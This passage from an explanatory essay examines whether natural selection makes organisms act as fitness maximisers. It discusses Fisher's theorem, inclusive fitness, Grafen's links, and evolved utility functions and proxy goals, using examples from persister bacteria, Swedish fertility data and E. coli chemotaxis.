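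To calculate that part, we need the *average effect* of each gene variant, which is roughly how much fitness would change if a random individual had one more copy of it. The *additive genetic variance* is the variation in fitness that we can account for by adding up these effects. We then take the new gene frequencies, keep the old average effects, and work out what mean fitness would have been. Fisher's theorem is about the difference between this figure and the old mean. For separate generations it reads:

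partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

We can check this in the game, where all the variance is additive because offspring are copies of their parents. In generation 0, half the population has fitness 1.5 and half has fitness 3. Everyone is 0.75 away from the mean of 2.25, so the variance is 0.75², or 0.5625. Dividing this by the mean gives a partial change of 0.25. If both types kept their old fitnesses in generation 1, when one third are cooperators and two thirds are defectors, the mean would be 2.5, which is 0.25 higher, as calculated. The actual mean is 1.89, which is 0.61 lower than 2.5, because both types do worse when there are fewer cooperators to meet. Fisher attributed this further change to the environment, in which he included the frequencies of other genes.

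The theorem holds in this simple case because selection multiplies each type's share by its fitness divided by the mean fitness. If each type's fitness stays the same, the new mean is the average of the squared fitnesses divided by the old mean. Subtracting the old mean gives the increase in mean fitness, which equals the variance in fitness divided by the old mean.

On this reading, selection always improves a population for the conditions of a moment earlier. Price concluded that, because conditions keep changing, mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". This did not trouble Fisher, who measured fitness as a rate of growth. A species whose growth rate stayed above zero would overrun the world, and one whose rate stayed below zero would die out, so the total change in mean fitness had to stay near zero.

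Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defend this way of dividing up the change with an example. In many bird populations, birds that lay more eggs have higher fitness and the number of eggs is partly heritable, yet clutches do not get larger. One possible explanation is that aggressive birds win larger territories and can raise more young there. Selection makes the birds more aggressive, but the amount of land is fixed, so the average territory stays the same size and the tougher competition exactly cancels the gain from aggression.

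Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether Fisher's partial change is the part of the change in mean fitness that selection causes. Grafen, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, argues that Fisher had a sound intuition but explained it badly. Birch denies that the partial change isolates the effect of selection, because selection also changes the average effects when it changes gene frequencies. In the game, for example, selection caused the shortage of cooperators that made everyone worse off. Okasha suggests reading the theorem as a statement about selection in a constant environment, counting other genes as part of the environment. Birch replies that selection cannot leave such an environment constant when fitness depends on gene frequencies, so the theorem, read this way, has no content in these cases.

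Fisher's theorem is therefore true but does not support the adaptive landscape. Frank (2011), in *Wright’s adaptive landscape versus Fisher’s fundamental theorem*, argues that the two were not rival theories, because Wright modelled how actual populations change over time and Fisher did not.

### Hamilton's rule and inclusive fitness

If organisms behave as if maximising something, their own number of offspring is not a promising candidate, because many animals help relatives at a cost to themselves. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how a gene for such help can spread. According to *Hamilton's rule*, it spreads when

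r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has. The relatedness r measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the same gene than a random member of the population, and is one half for full siblings. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more, r × b is 1.5, which is greater than 1, so the gene spreads.

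*Inclusive fitness* extends this calculation to everything an organism does. It is the organism's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by relatedness. Offspring that the sister would have had without help don't count. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, note that textbooks often depart from Hamilton's definition by adding up the relatives' total reproduction. Hamilton proved that selection increases mean inclusive fitness when the effects of genes simply add up.

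The effects of cooperating do not add up in the game. Suppose each player meets a relative of the same type with probability r, and a random member of the population otherwise. In a population of defectors, a cooperator loses 1, because it gets 0 instead of 1, and its partner gains 4, because the partner gets 5 instead of 1. By Hamilton's rule, cooperation should spread if r is above 1/4. But a rare cooperator gets 3 when it meets another cooperator and 0 otherwise, an average of 3r, while the defectors get 1. Cooperation therefore spreads only if r is above 1/3. The rule fails because cooperation is worth less when both partners do it. If the effects added up, each would get 1 − 1 + 4 = 4, but they get 3.

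Benjamin Allen and Martin Nowak, who study the mathematics of evolution, object to inclusive fitness for this kind of reason. To calculate it, a biologist has to separate the offspring an organism has because of its own behaviour from those it has because of the behaviour of others. When the effects of these behaviours are not additive, the offspring cannot in general be separated this way, so the individual has no inclusive fitness to maximise.

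Defenders of inclusive fitness have two replies. The first is to estimate b and c statistically, as the averages that best fit the whole population. Hamilton's rule then always gives the right direction of change. Allen and Nowak answer that these averages shift whenever the population changes, so the rule describes what happened without predicting it. The second reply is that evolution often proceeds by small steps. If a mutation makes its carriers cooperate in only 1 percent of encounters, two carriers who meet will both cooperate about once in 10,000 encounters, so the missing payoff hardly matters and the threshold is very close to 1/4. Inclusive fitness is therefore a good approximation for gradual change, but not for mutations with large effects.

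### Grafen's links

Alan Grafen has tried to put the claim about organisms on a formal footing in a project called Formal Darwinism, which Birch examines in detail. On one side Grafen uses an equation of Price's, in which a gene's frequency changes according to how strongly carrying it goes with having more offspring. On the other he uses the economist's model of choice, with a set of feasible options and a quantity to maximise. He then proves four links between them:

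- If every organism does the best it can, there is no selection, and no feasible alternative would spread.
- If all organisms fall short of the best equally, there is no selection, but a better alternative would spread if it appeared.
- If some do better than others, genes change in frequency according to how strongly they go with doing better.
- If there is no selection and no feasible alternative would spread, every organism is doing the best it can.

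In the original 2002 version, the maximised quantity was an organism's expected number of offspring relative to the population mean. In 2006 Grafen used inclusive fitness to extend the links to social behaviour. The proofs assume that there are no mutations, that all organisms face the same problem, and that each of a parent's gene copies is equally likely to be passed on. They also assume that fitness does not depend on how common a behaviour is, which excludes the game of cooperators and defectors.

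Sickle-cell anaemia shows why the links do not prove that selection produces maximisers. If everyone had exactly one copy of the sickle variant, everyone would have the best genotype, and by Grafen's definition there would be no selection. But a quarter of the next generation would have two copies and a quarter would have none, so with the fitnesses used earlier, mean fitness would drop from 1 to 0.775. The population would later settle at a stable mixture in which most people do not have the best genotype. The absence of selection, in Grafen's sense, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable population. Grafen himself has raised such cases and accepts that they may cast doubt on the value of the links.

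Another defence concerns the very long run. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops because of its genetics, until new mutations let it move on. In the sickle-cell case, a mutation might one day protect against malaria without causing anaemia. The final stop is a Nash equilibrium, where each organism does as well as it can given what the others do. The population can reach it only if suitable mutations arise and the environment stays the same for long enough, and theory alone cannot establish that either condition was met. Birch recommends looking for maximisation principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether a particular trait evolved under those conditions.

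### Groups with limited migration

Lehmann and colleagues asked what social organisms would appear to maximise if many of their neighbours were relatives. Their model has infinitely many patches, each with the same number of adults, who interact and reproduce asexually. Some offspring migrate to other patches and the rest stay, and all then compete for the places of adults that have died. Because some offspring stay, neighbours are often related, and relatives often compete for the same places.

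Behaviour is *uninvadable* in this model if the descendants of every single mutant that behaves differently are certain to die out. To check this, Lehmann and colleagues follow the mutant's family in its patch until no member is left there. They average the fitness of all the members over that period and call this average *lineage fitness*. The residents' behaviour is uninvadable if no mutant has a higher lineage fitness than the residents.

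They ask whether there is a goal function that would lead a population to settle on exactly the behaviours that mutants cannot invade, if each individual freely chose what to do to maximise it, given what the others did.

They first tried the textbook version of inclusive fitness as the individual's goal: its own fitness plus its neighbours' fitness weighted by relatedness. They tested it on pairs of neighbours whose reproduction depends on each other's effort. When one neighbour's effort strongly reduced the value of the other's and few offspring migrated, evolution could settle on a level of effort that individuals with this goal would abandon. When the two efforts reinforced each other, individuals with this goal could settle on a level that mutants could invade.

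A second function did better. It averages the individual's own fitness over the cases in which none, one or more of its neighbours behave as it does, and weights each case by how often those neighbours would be its relatives. But this function can also fail when a behaviour changes how many relatives live nearby. Lineage fitness covers many generations, during which selection changes who lives near whom, and a function with fixed weights for one individual's choice cannot in general capture this. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that no simple and general goal function for individuals exists.

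They found exceptions. If all offspring migrate, neighbours are unrelated, and each individual acts as if maximising its own fitness given what others do. If siblings interact before they all disperse, each acts as if maximising r times the payoff it would get if its sibling acted the same way, plus 1 − r times its actual payoff. In the game, this function gives a lone cooperator 3r, which yields the correct threshold of r = 1/3.

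The most general positive result concerns weak selection, where payoffs affect survival or reproduction only slightly. The pattern of relatives in each patch is then almost the same as it would be without selection, so the weights can stay fixed. For two neighbours the goal function is:

(1 − λ)(1 − r) × own payoff
\+ (1 − λ)r × the payoff if both did the same
\+ λ(1 − r) × (own payoff − neighbour's payoff)

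The number λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly neighbours compete for places in their patch. An individual acts as if it cared about its own payoff, about what would happen if everyone in its group behaved as it does, and about outdoing its neighbours.

Local competition can outweigh close relatedness. If one adult per patch dies at a time and one offspring in ten migrates, the formulas of Lehmann and colleagues give an r of 9/11 and a λ of about 0.68, which gives weights of about 0.058, 0.261 and 0.124. In a population where everyone cooperates, a cooperator scores 0.058 × 3 + 0.261 × 3 + 0.124 × 0, or about 0.96. A defector scores 0.058 × 5 + 0.261 × 1 + 0.124 × 5, or about 1.17, so defectors can invade. A relatedness above 1/2 would keep them out among siblings who disperse afterwards, but it is not enough here because the neighbour that benefits from cooperation also competes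 for the cooperator's place.

The result covers any kind of game, but not behaviour that affects migration. The weights depend on migration and death rates, so if more offspring began to migrate, different behaviour might become uninvadable and an observer would have to refit the function. An organism that inherited its behaviour would still behave as its ancestors did. So even under weak selection, the function describes which behaviours last in a given population, and an individual moved to a different population may not follow it.

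### Unity of purpose

All these attempts assume that the goal belongs to the organism. In a 2018 book, Okasha asks when biologists are justified in treating organisms this way. For example, they might say that a cactus grows spines in order to survive, without meaning that it plans. He requires *unity of purpose*, which means that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. If parts of the organism evolved to serve conflicting ends, no single goal explains its traits.

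Genes that spread at the organism's expense test this condition. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy, make the plant unable to produce pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen, so these genes spread if the plant makes more seeds instead. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha concludes that male sterility is not a goal of the plant, although we can think of it as a goal of the mitochondrial genes.

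Another example is *meiotic drive*, in which a gene variant gets into more than its fair half of an animal's sperm or eggs. Suppose a variant reaches 90 percent of its carrier's offspring but reduces the number of offspring from 10 to 8. On average, 7.2 offspring will inherit it, whereas 5 out of 10 would inherit an ordinary variant. It can therefore spread even though it lowers its carriers' fitness. Grafen's links exclude such cases because they hold only if parents pass on their genes fairly.

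The condition also limits which groups can be described as agents. On Okasha's account, a group qualifies only if it resembles a single organism, as some insect colonies do, because its members' selfish interests otherwise divide it.

Wilson objects that if any conflicting trait violates the condition, few organisms would meet it. Okasha does not intend it that strictly, but if some disunity is acceptable, it is unclear when a biologist must stop treating the organism as an agent and treat its genes as agents instead. Wilson's example is the red fire ant. Workers with one variant of a gene called Gp-9 kill queens that lack that variant, probably recognising them by smell. One could say that the variant's goal is to eliminate its competitor. But the whole ant detects and kills the queen, so one could equally well treat the worker as the agent. Wilson adds that people also have conflicting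 motives, and we still regard them as agents.

The biologist Andy Gardner objects that scientists should judge the idea of an agent by its usefulness rather than its philosophical tidiness. He also claims that, under Fisher's theorem, the individual organism is the agent and maximises its own fitness. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, sides with Okasha, who replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Price's reading of the theorem supports that reply, because it takes the theorem to describe a partial change in a population's mean fitness, which does not show that any organism maximises anything.

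Okasha concludes that no general theory justifies the assumption of fitness maximisation, so biologists have to justify it with evidence about particular traits. Veit takes agency to be a matter of degree on this account, and thinks biologists should establish what selection acted on before they call anything an agent. For instance, they could call a beehive an agent only after much research into how selection had shaped it.

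## What goals does natural selection give to organisms?

Even where selection favours behaviour that increases fitness, organisms usually pursue something other than fitness. People enjoy sugar, sex and praise without calculating how many descendants will result. A *proxy goal* is something an organism pursues because it was correlated with reproductive success among its ancestors. Several economists have tried to explain why selection would produce organisms with proxy goals, rather than organisms that want descendants and work out how to have them.

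### The owner and the manager

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare selection to the owner of a firm and the organism to its manager. The owner wants profit but does not see the firm's daily running, so she designs a contract that gives the manager a reason to use what he knows for her benefit. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, with the owner as principal and the manager as agent. In the biological version, fitness corresponds to profit and the utility function to the contract. The organism can see where the berries are this week, and selection could not have built in that knowledge. But one lifetime is too short to learn everything that matters, such as the long-run benefits of a varied diet, and an inherited taste for variety can make up for this.

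Organisms inherit slightly different utility functions, and the functions that lead to the most offspring become common. To predict which functions these will be, economists ask what a designer would choose if it cared only about fitness. The designer is a metaphor, as Rayo and Robson (2012) say in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*. This shortcut assumes that the right variants arise and that genetics does not interfere, as it did in the sickle-cell case.

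### Why not fixed responses?

An organism might not need a utility function if it inherited the right response to every situation. Rayo and Robson describe such an automaton as having a utility of 1 for the best action in its circumstances and 0 for any other. This is much like Dewey's empty construction. They think such an automaton is unrealistic for humans because the list of responses would be immense.

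Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, illustrates how utility numbers can replace a larger set of separate responses. If an animal may have to choose between any two of 100 foods, it would need 4,950 responses to have one for each pair, but 100 utility numbers would produce the same choices. A new food would require one more number instead of 100 more responses.

Robson's main answer, in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), is that utility functions help organisms cope with novelty. He imagines an individual choosing repeatedly between two options that yield food at unknown rates. If its utility for food matches the effect of food on its expected number of offspring, a simple rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probabilities leads it to the better option, whatever the rates are. Conversely, he proved that an individual following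 any rule that succeeds for all possible rates must choose as if it had this utility function.

A fixed response may be good enough when the same problem recurs in every generation. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen found in the 1930s that a greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to her nest with her bill, and often completes the movement even if someone removes the egg halfway through.

There is some evidence that animals also represent utilities in the brain. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment in which Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) had two monkeys choose between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble, and worked out each monkey's utility function from its choices. They then gave the monkeys unexpected amounts of juice and recorded from neurons that release dopamine. The firing rates rose with the amount of juice in much the same way as the utilities did. Robson and Robalino conclude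 that utility is neural activity that drives choice. The match is better evidence that utility is neural activity than that this activity drives choice, since a signal can follow the value of a reward without causing the choice, and researchers still disagree about what dopamine does.

### Why organisms want food as well as offspring

An organism with a utility function could still value offspring alone and treat food as a means to them. One problem is that it has too few offspring to learn reliably which choices produce more. In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual that tries each option once, picks whichever gave more offspring and tosses a coin after a tie settles on A only two times in three. Its expected number of offspring is then 14/9,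 or about 1.56, against 1.67 for an individual born with a preference for A. Over ten generations, the ratio of the type with the inborn preference to the type that learns would almost double.

The link between sex and birth is even harder to learn. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 percent chance of leading to a successful birth. Someone who valued nothing except having children would have to discover this link from births that are rare and happen nine months later.

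Rayo and Robson show how a taste for an activity can make up for knowledge that the organism lacks. Suppose an animal forages for x hours. Each hour adds the same amount to its fitness, while fatigue and danger reduce its fitness by x²/2 in total. If an hour adds 6 units, the best choice is 6 hours, which maximises 6x − x²/2. Suppose, however, that the animal's own observations suggest 6 units an hour, conditions over many past generations suggest 10, and the best estimate is their average, 8. The animal should then forage for 8 hours, but it knows nothing about past generations.

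An inborn liking for foraging can correct this. If the animal gets additional utility of 10x − x²/2 from foraging, its total utility is 16x − x², which is highest at 8 hours. By its own estimate, the last two hours reduce its fitness, but it likes foraging enough to continue. Rayo and Robson prove that a suitable addition exists for many other cases, provided that the best amount of the activity always rises as the evidence becomes more favourable.

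The correction works only while past conditions remain a good guide to present ones. If the environment changes so that the inherited figure should be 2 instead of 10, the best estimate is 4 units an hour and the animal should forage for 4 hours, for a net gain of 8. But an animal with the old taste still forages for 8 hours and gains nothing. An animal that cared only about fitness would forage for 6 hours and gain 6.

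Samuelson and Swinkels show that an organism that judged its circumstances perfectly would do best to value only reproductive success, but for one that misjudges its evidence, some taste for intermediate things, such as eating, is nearly always useful. The taste only needs to make up for what the organism overlooks. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate liking for courtship. A small change in a taste matters only when the animal is almost undecided, so the best strength for a liking of food is the one at which eating in those cases neither helps nor harms the animal on average.

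They use this idea to explain temptation. An ancestor who judged that hunting was too dangerous that day was often right, because hunting conditions changed quickly and people could observe them. An ancestor who judged that he didn't need to eat the meat in front of him was wrong more often, because famine could come without warning. A stronger pull towards food that is already there would therefore help, and selection could produce it by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten.

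Suppose a person gets 5 units of utility from eating salad and 3 from eating steak, but loses 4 if she sees an uneaten steak. In a steakhouse she orders steak, because salad would give her only 1. When she chooses where to eat, she prefers a salad bar, which gives her 5, to a steakhouse, which gives her 3. A utility function that ranks only the meals she eats can't fit both choices, but one that also counts the food she leaves uneaten can. Samuelson and Swinkels have shown that selection could favour such a function under their assumptions about hunting and famine, but this is not evidence that it did.

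The origin of a desire for status is less clear. One possible explanation comes from Rayo and Robson, who show that selection can favour a utility function that makes people want to keep up with a neighbour if his behaviour reveals something about the conditions they share. Robson wrote in 2001 that several explanations of status-seeking were plausible but none was definitive.

### Utility that changes with experience

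Robson compares an animal's sense of value to a voltmeter, which gives a useful reading only when set to the right range. In a simple example, an animal can feel only "good" or "poor" about a patch of food. It chooses between two patches at a time, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and picks at random if they feel the same. If the line between "good" and "poor" is at 50, both patches fall on the same side half the time. The animal picks the worse one in half of those cases, so it makes a mistake in a quarter of its choices.

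If conditions improve and every patch is now worth between 60 and 100, all of them feel good and the animal chooses wrongly half the time. Moving the line to 80 brings its error rate back to a quarter. A patch worth 70, which used to feel good, now feels poor. An animal with nine well-placed lines would choose wrongly only 5 percent of the time, but it would still need to move them when conditions changed.

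Experiments have found effects of this kind. According to Robson, David Zeaman reported in 1949 that rats that were switched from a small reward to a large one ran faster than rats that had always received the large one. Tremblay and Schultz (1999) found neurons in monkeys that responded to whichever of two rewards the monkey preferred, so the same reward produced strong activity when the alternative was worse and weak activity when it was better.

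Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, apply the same reasoning to happiness. In their model, selection favours a happiness function that measures success against a moving benchmark, which can depend on a person's own past and on her peers' success. Happiness therefore keeps returning to its usual level. Robson and Samuelson (2010) argue that people can usefully overestimate how happy a choice will make them, because the feelings that guide a decision and those that follow it serve different functions.

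An animal's preferences can stay consistent even when its benchmark moves. In the patch example, only the animal's pattern of mistakes changes, and it never systematically prefers the worse patch. But choices that extend over time can depend on the benchmark. Robson and Robalino show that when income keeps rising, the benchmark lags behind and each payment feels better than usual. Someone who chooses by how she expects to feel may then prefer a rising income for its own sake. To predict her choices, an observer would need a function that includes her history.

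### Executing adaptations

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides described organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness. On their view, an organism is a collection of specialised mechanisms, each of which exists because it solved some problem for the organism's ancestors. The mechanisms respond to particular cues and keep responding when the cues no longer indicate any benefit.

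Artificial sweeteners provide such a case. Spurrett (2018) notes in *The Descent of Preferences* that they activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. People go on enjoying them after learning that they contain no energy, which counts against the idea that people seek fitness itself, but not against Robson's account, because an organism with a utility function for sweetness would behave the same way. Tooby and Cosmides agree with the economists that organisms pursue proxies for fitness, but they disagree about whether organisms weigh these proxies against one another in a single utility function.

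To separate these views, an experimenter can change the value of an outcome and see whether the animal changes the behaviour that leads to it. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with illness while the lever was absent. When the lever returned, it delivered no pellets, so pressing could not teach the rats that its outcome had become unpleasant. They still pressed it less, so they must have connected the lever with the pellets and the pellets with their new value. In a follow-up study, Adams found that rats with much longer training continued to press. The same kind of animal can therefore act on the value of an outcome or, after longer training, out of habit.

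Spurrett's position lies between the two pictures. He argues that preferences help an animal choose efficiently when its needs and surroundings are complicated, but that no organism represents the value of all its options completely and consistently. For example, an animal might have detailed preferences among foods but use some other mechanism to switch between feeding and hiding. A utility function for food would then predict what the animal eats but not when it stops eating to hide.

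### Independent and shared risk

So far, the best utility function has depended on what the organism knows. It can also depend on whether other members of its type share its luck. Suppose every individual of a risky type leaves 1 or 4 offspring with equal chance, while every individual of a safe type leaves 2.2 on average, whatever happens. (For simplicity, parents die after reproducing and offspring are copies of their parents.)

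If each risky individual's outcome is independent of the others', about half of a large population of them leaves 1 offspring each and half leaves 4 in every generation. The risky type therefore grows by a factor of 2.5 per generation and outgrows the safe type.

If all risky individuals share the same luck, as they might with the weather, the whole type multiplies by 4 in a good generation and by 1 in a bad one. Over one good and one bad generation, it multiplies by 4, which is the same as doubling each generation. This factor of 2 is the geometric mean of 1 and 4, the square root of their product. The safe type multiplies by 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84 over two generations, so it outgrows the risky type in the long run.

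| Type | Long-run growth per generation | Growth over 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, independent luck | 2.5 | about 91 million times |
| Safe | 2.2 | about 7.1 million times |
| Risky, shared luck (ten good and ten bad generations) | 2.0 | about 1.0 million times |

The *expected* size of the risky population after 20 generations is the same with shared luck as with independent luck. But with shared luck, a few very lucky histories account for most of that average, and the risky type has only about a 25 percent chance of being ahead of the safe type after 20 generations and about 3 percent after 200.

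The two risky types face the same lottery as individuals, so an expected-utility maximiser who cares only about her own offspring must value them equally. Yet selection favours one over the safe type and not the other. *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) showed that selection can even favour a lottery that is worse for the individual in every respect. An equal chance of 1 or 3.8 offspring produces growth of 2.4 if the risk is independent, compared with 2.0 for an equal chance of 1 or 4 if the risk is shared.

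The result depends on how the organisms reproduce. Robson and Robalino discuss a model by Robatto and Szentes in which births happen continuously and an individual's age makes no difference. Fluctuating growth rates then average out over time, so shared risk does no harm. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, found that age usually matters. Shared risk to fertility can increase long-run growth when it affects the young under certain conditions, and reduce it when it affects the old.

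Oprea and Robalino (2024) looked for a dislike of shared risk in people. Their subjects chose how many of 50 boxes to stack, knowing that a laser would fire at a random height. Each box earned money, but a subject whose stack was hit earned nothing. Subjects took less risk when the same shot also decided the earnings of 30 other people, even when their choice did not affect those people's stacks. The effect disappeared when the subject's stack hung from the ceiling, so that her luck tended to be the opposite of the others'. This fits the theory, but the difference was small, and sharing a monetary risk with 30 strangers in a laboratory is very different from sharing a reproductive risk. Robson and Orr (2021) suggest that the same dislike helps to explain why people invest less in the stock market than their caution about other risks would predict.

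### Spreading bets

When luck is shared, a lineage can grow faster by mixing risky and safe behaviour than by always doing one or the other. Suppose a gene makes each carrier take the gamble with 30 percent probability and play safe otherwise. The lineage then multiplies by 1.84 in a bad generation and 2.74 in a good one, which gives a long-run factor of about 2.25, compared with 2.2 for the safe type. Biologists call this *bet-hedging*. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) similarly shows that a population whose members have different attitudes to shared risk achieves the highest long-run growth.

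In many bacterial populations, a few cells called *persisters* stop growing or grow very slowly, which lets them survive antibiotics that kill their genetically identical neighbours. In 2004 Nathalie Balaban and colleagues followed single cells of *Escherichia coli* under a microscope before, during and after treatment with the antibiotic ampicillin. To have enough persisters to observe, they used mutants in which about one cell in 100 is a persister, compared with at most one in 100,000 in ordinary strains. The cells that survived had been growing slowly or not at all before the treatment. They later resumed growth, and most of their descendants were again vulnerable to the drug.

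Dormant bacteria, called persisters, can survive an antibiotic but are outgrown by their relatives when there is none, so the best share of persisters should depend on how often antibiotics come. Van den Bergh and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Frequency of antibiotic application drives rapid evolutionary adaptation of Escherichia coli persistence* by treating populations at different intervals. The share of persisters evolved to match the frequency of treatment, in line with bet-hedging theory. Under daily doses, single mutations raised the surviving share to between 20 and 100 percent.

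Assigning a utility function to each cell would mean attributing different preferences to identical cells in identical conditions. It is simpler to say that the genotype has a strategy of making some of its cells dormant at random. Selection here increases the long-run growth of the genotype, and a single cell may do badly as part of the strategy that achieves it.

### When distorted preferences pay

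Selection can also favour preferences that differ from an organism's own interests if others react to those preferences. Suppose two animals feed in the same patch. Because the food runs down, each animal gains 12 minus their combined foraging hours for every hour it forages. If each maximises its own gain, each forages for 4 hours and gains 4 × (12 − 8) = 16.

Now suppose one of them is greedy and behaves as if the 12 were 15. It forages for longer, and the other animal does best to cut back. They settle at 6 hours and 3 hours. The greedy animal gains 6 × (12 − 9) = 18, more than it would have gained by trying to maximise its actual gain, and the other gains only 9. The greedy animal does better only because the other forages less. If the other had stayed at 4 hours, the greedy animal would have foraged for 5.5 hours and gained only 13.75.

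Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel proved a general version of this result in *What to Maximize If You Must*. In almost every game, some degree of almost any kind of distortion benefits a player because it changes how opponents play. Selection that favours higher payoffs will therefore not lead the population to maximise payoffs. They also showed that this can hold when players observe one another's preferences imperfectly.

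A distortion that benefits one individual can harm everyone once it is common. In the example, greed spreads until both animals behave as if the 12 were 14.4. Each then forages for 4.8 hours and gains 11.52, less than the 16 it would gain if neither were greedy. Neither could do better by becoming a little more or less greedy. An observer who inferred the animals' utility function from their choices would correctly predict how long they forage but overestimate how much they benefit from foraging.

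### Low fertility as a test

People in rich countries have food, medicine and money that their ancestors lacked, yet women in most of these countries now have fewer than two children on average. Fertility fell as incomes rose, which Rayo and Robson treat as striking evidence that people give up expected offspring for other things.

A defender of fitness maximisation could reply that smaller families lead to more descendants in later generations, because parents with fewer children can invest more in each, and successful children might have larger families themselves. The effect would have to be large. If a couple with four children has eight grandchildren, a couple with two children needs each of them to have four children just to match that number.

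*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this with Swedish records. It traced the descendants of about 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929, covering four generations in all. People with fewer children had descendants who were more successful socially and economically, especially if the family was already well off. But those descendants did not have more children themselves, so people with small families had fewer descendants in the long run.

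The study is strong evidence against the idea that small families maximise the number of descendants, at least over this period. It was observational, so family size may have been correlated with other traits. It also covers four generations without a war on Swedish territory, so it cannot show whether wealth protects a lineage in a rare disaster, which could matter a great deal when risk is shared. But anyone who relies on this possibility has to show that such disasters were common enough and that wealthy families survived them much better.

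One of several remaining explanations is that people pursue sex and status as their ancestors did, but contraception has broken the link between sex and children. Daniel Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, surveyed more than 400 men in Quebec and estimated how many conceptions their sex lives would have produced without contraception. Men of higher status had more estimated conceptions but not more children. The data are self-reported, but the results are what one would expect if people still pursued sex and status even though these no longer led to more children.

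Contraception alone does not explain why people who can afford more children choose not to have them. Goodman and colleagues favour an explanation based on competition, in which parents have fewer children because raising a socially successful child has become expensive. Lesley Newson and colleagues (2005), in *Why are modern families small?*, emphasise culture instead. In modern societies, people talk less with relatives, who have an evolutionary interest in encouraging them to have children, and more with friends and colleagues, who do not, so norms that favour large families gradually weaken. These explanations can all be partly true, and none of them implies that people try to maximise their number of descendants.

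More recent Swedish data complicate the idea that people trade children for wealth. Martin Kolk (2023), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing of Swedish men and women born 1940–70*, added up people's incomes between the ages of 20 and 60. Men with higher incomes had more children in every cohort. Among women, the relationship was negative in the older cohorts and positive in the younger ones. Higher income may not be the cause, since healthy people may be more likely to have both higher incomes and more children. The pattern also doesn't show that the rich maximise their fitness, because well-paid Swedes typically stop at two or three children when they could afford many more.

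## Does a bacterium have a utility function?

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is one of the best-understood organisms, so if a utility function describes its behaviour, we can compare that function with the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The two obvious candidates are the concentration of food around the cell, which it might maximise when it swims, and its growth, which it might maximise when it digests the food.

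### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments, or flagella. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell along in a fairly straight run. When they switch to clockwise, the bundle falls apart and the cell tumbles and ends up facing a new direction. Although it can't aim, the cell can change how long it runs before it tumbles. Biologists call the resulting drift along a chemical gradient *chemotaxis*.

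Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, describe the circuit that controls the tumbling.

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid serine.
2. The receptors control a protein called CheA, which adds phosphate to another protein, CheY. When more attractant binds, CheA becomes less active.
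3. CheY with phosphate binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. More attractant therefore means less of this CheY, fewer tumbles and longer runs. A protein called CheZ quickly removes the phosphate, which keeps the signal up to date.
4. Two enzymes slowly reset the receptors. CheR adds methyl groups, which make the receptors more active, and CheB removes them. If the attractant rises and then stays high, CheA gradually returns to its usual activity and the cell to its usual tumbling.

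The methyl groups change with a delay, so they act as a short memory of recent conditions and let the cell respond to whether those conditions have been getting better or worse. According to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the circuit can respond to a change of about one part in a thousand in the number of receptors that have bound attractant. The circuit responds to relative changes, so over a wide range a rise from 10 units to 11 has about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110.

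The circuit mostly does not measure whether the attractant is useful as food. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* lists the evidence that Julius Adler published in 1969. Some chemicals that the cells digest well do not attract them, and some that they can't digest do attract them. Some mutants can still digest a chemical but no longer swim towards it. Researchers now often use the attractant α-methylaspartate, a modified amino acid that *E. coli* senses but does not consume. The cells respond to a cue that normally goes with food, as people do when they enjoy artificial sweeteners.

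The chemicals that attract bacteria are usually a good guide to food. The review *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) reports that the strongest attractants within a chemical class are often the ones that bacteria consume first. It also notes that some chemicals influence swimming through their effects on metabolism or the cell's energy supply, so the steering responds at least partly to nutrition. But *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, seems to follow some amino acids because they lead to plant roots or decaying matter, not for their immediate food value.

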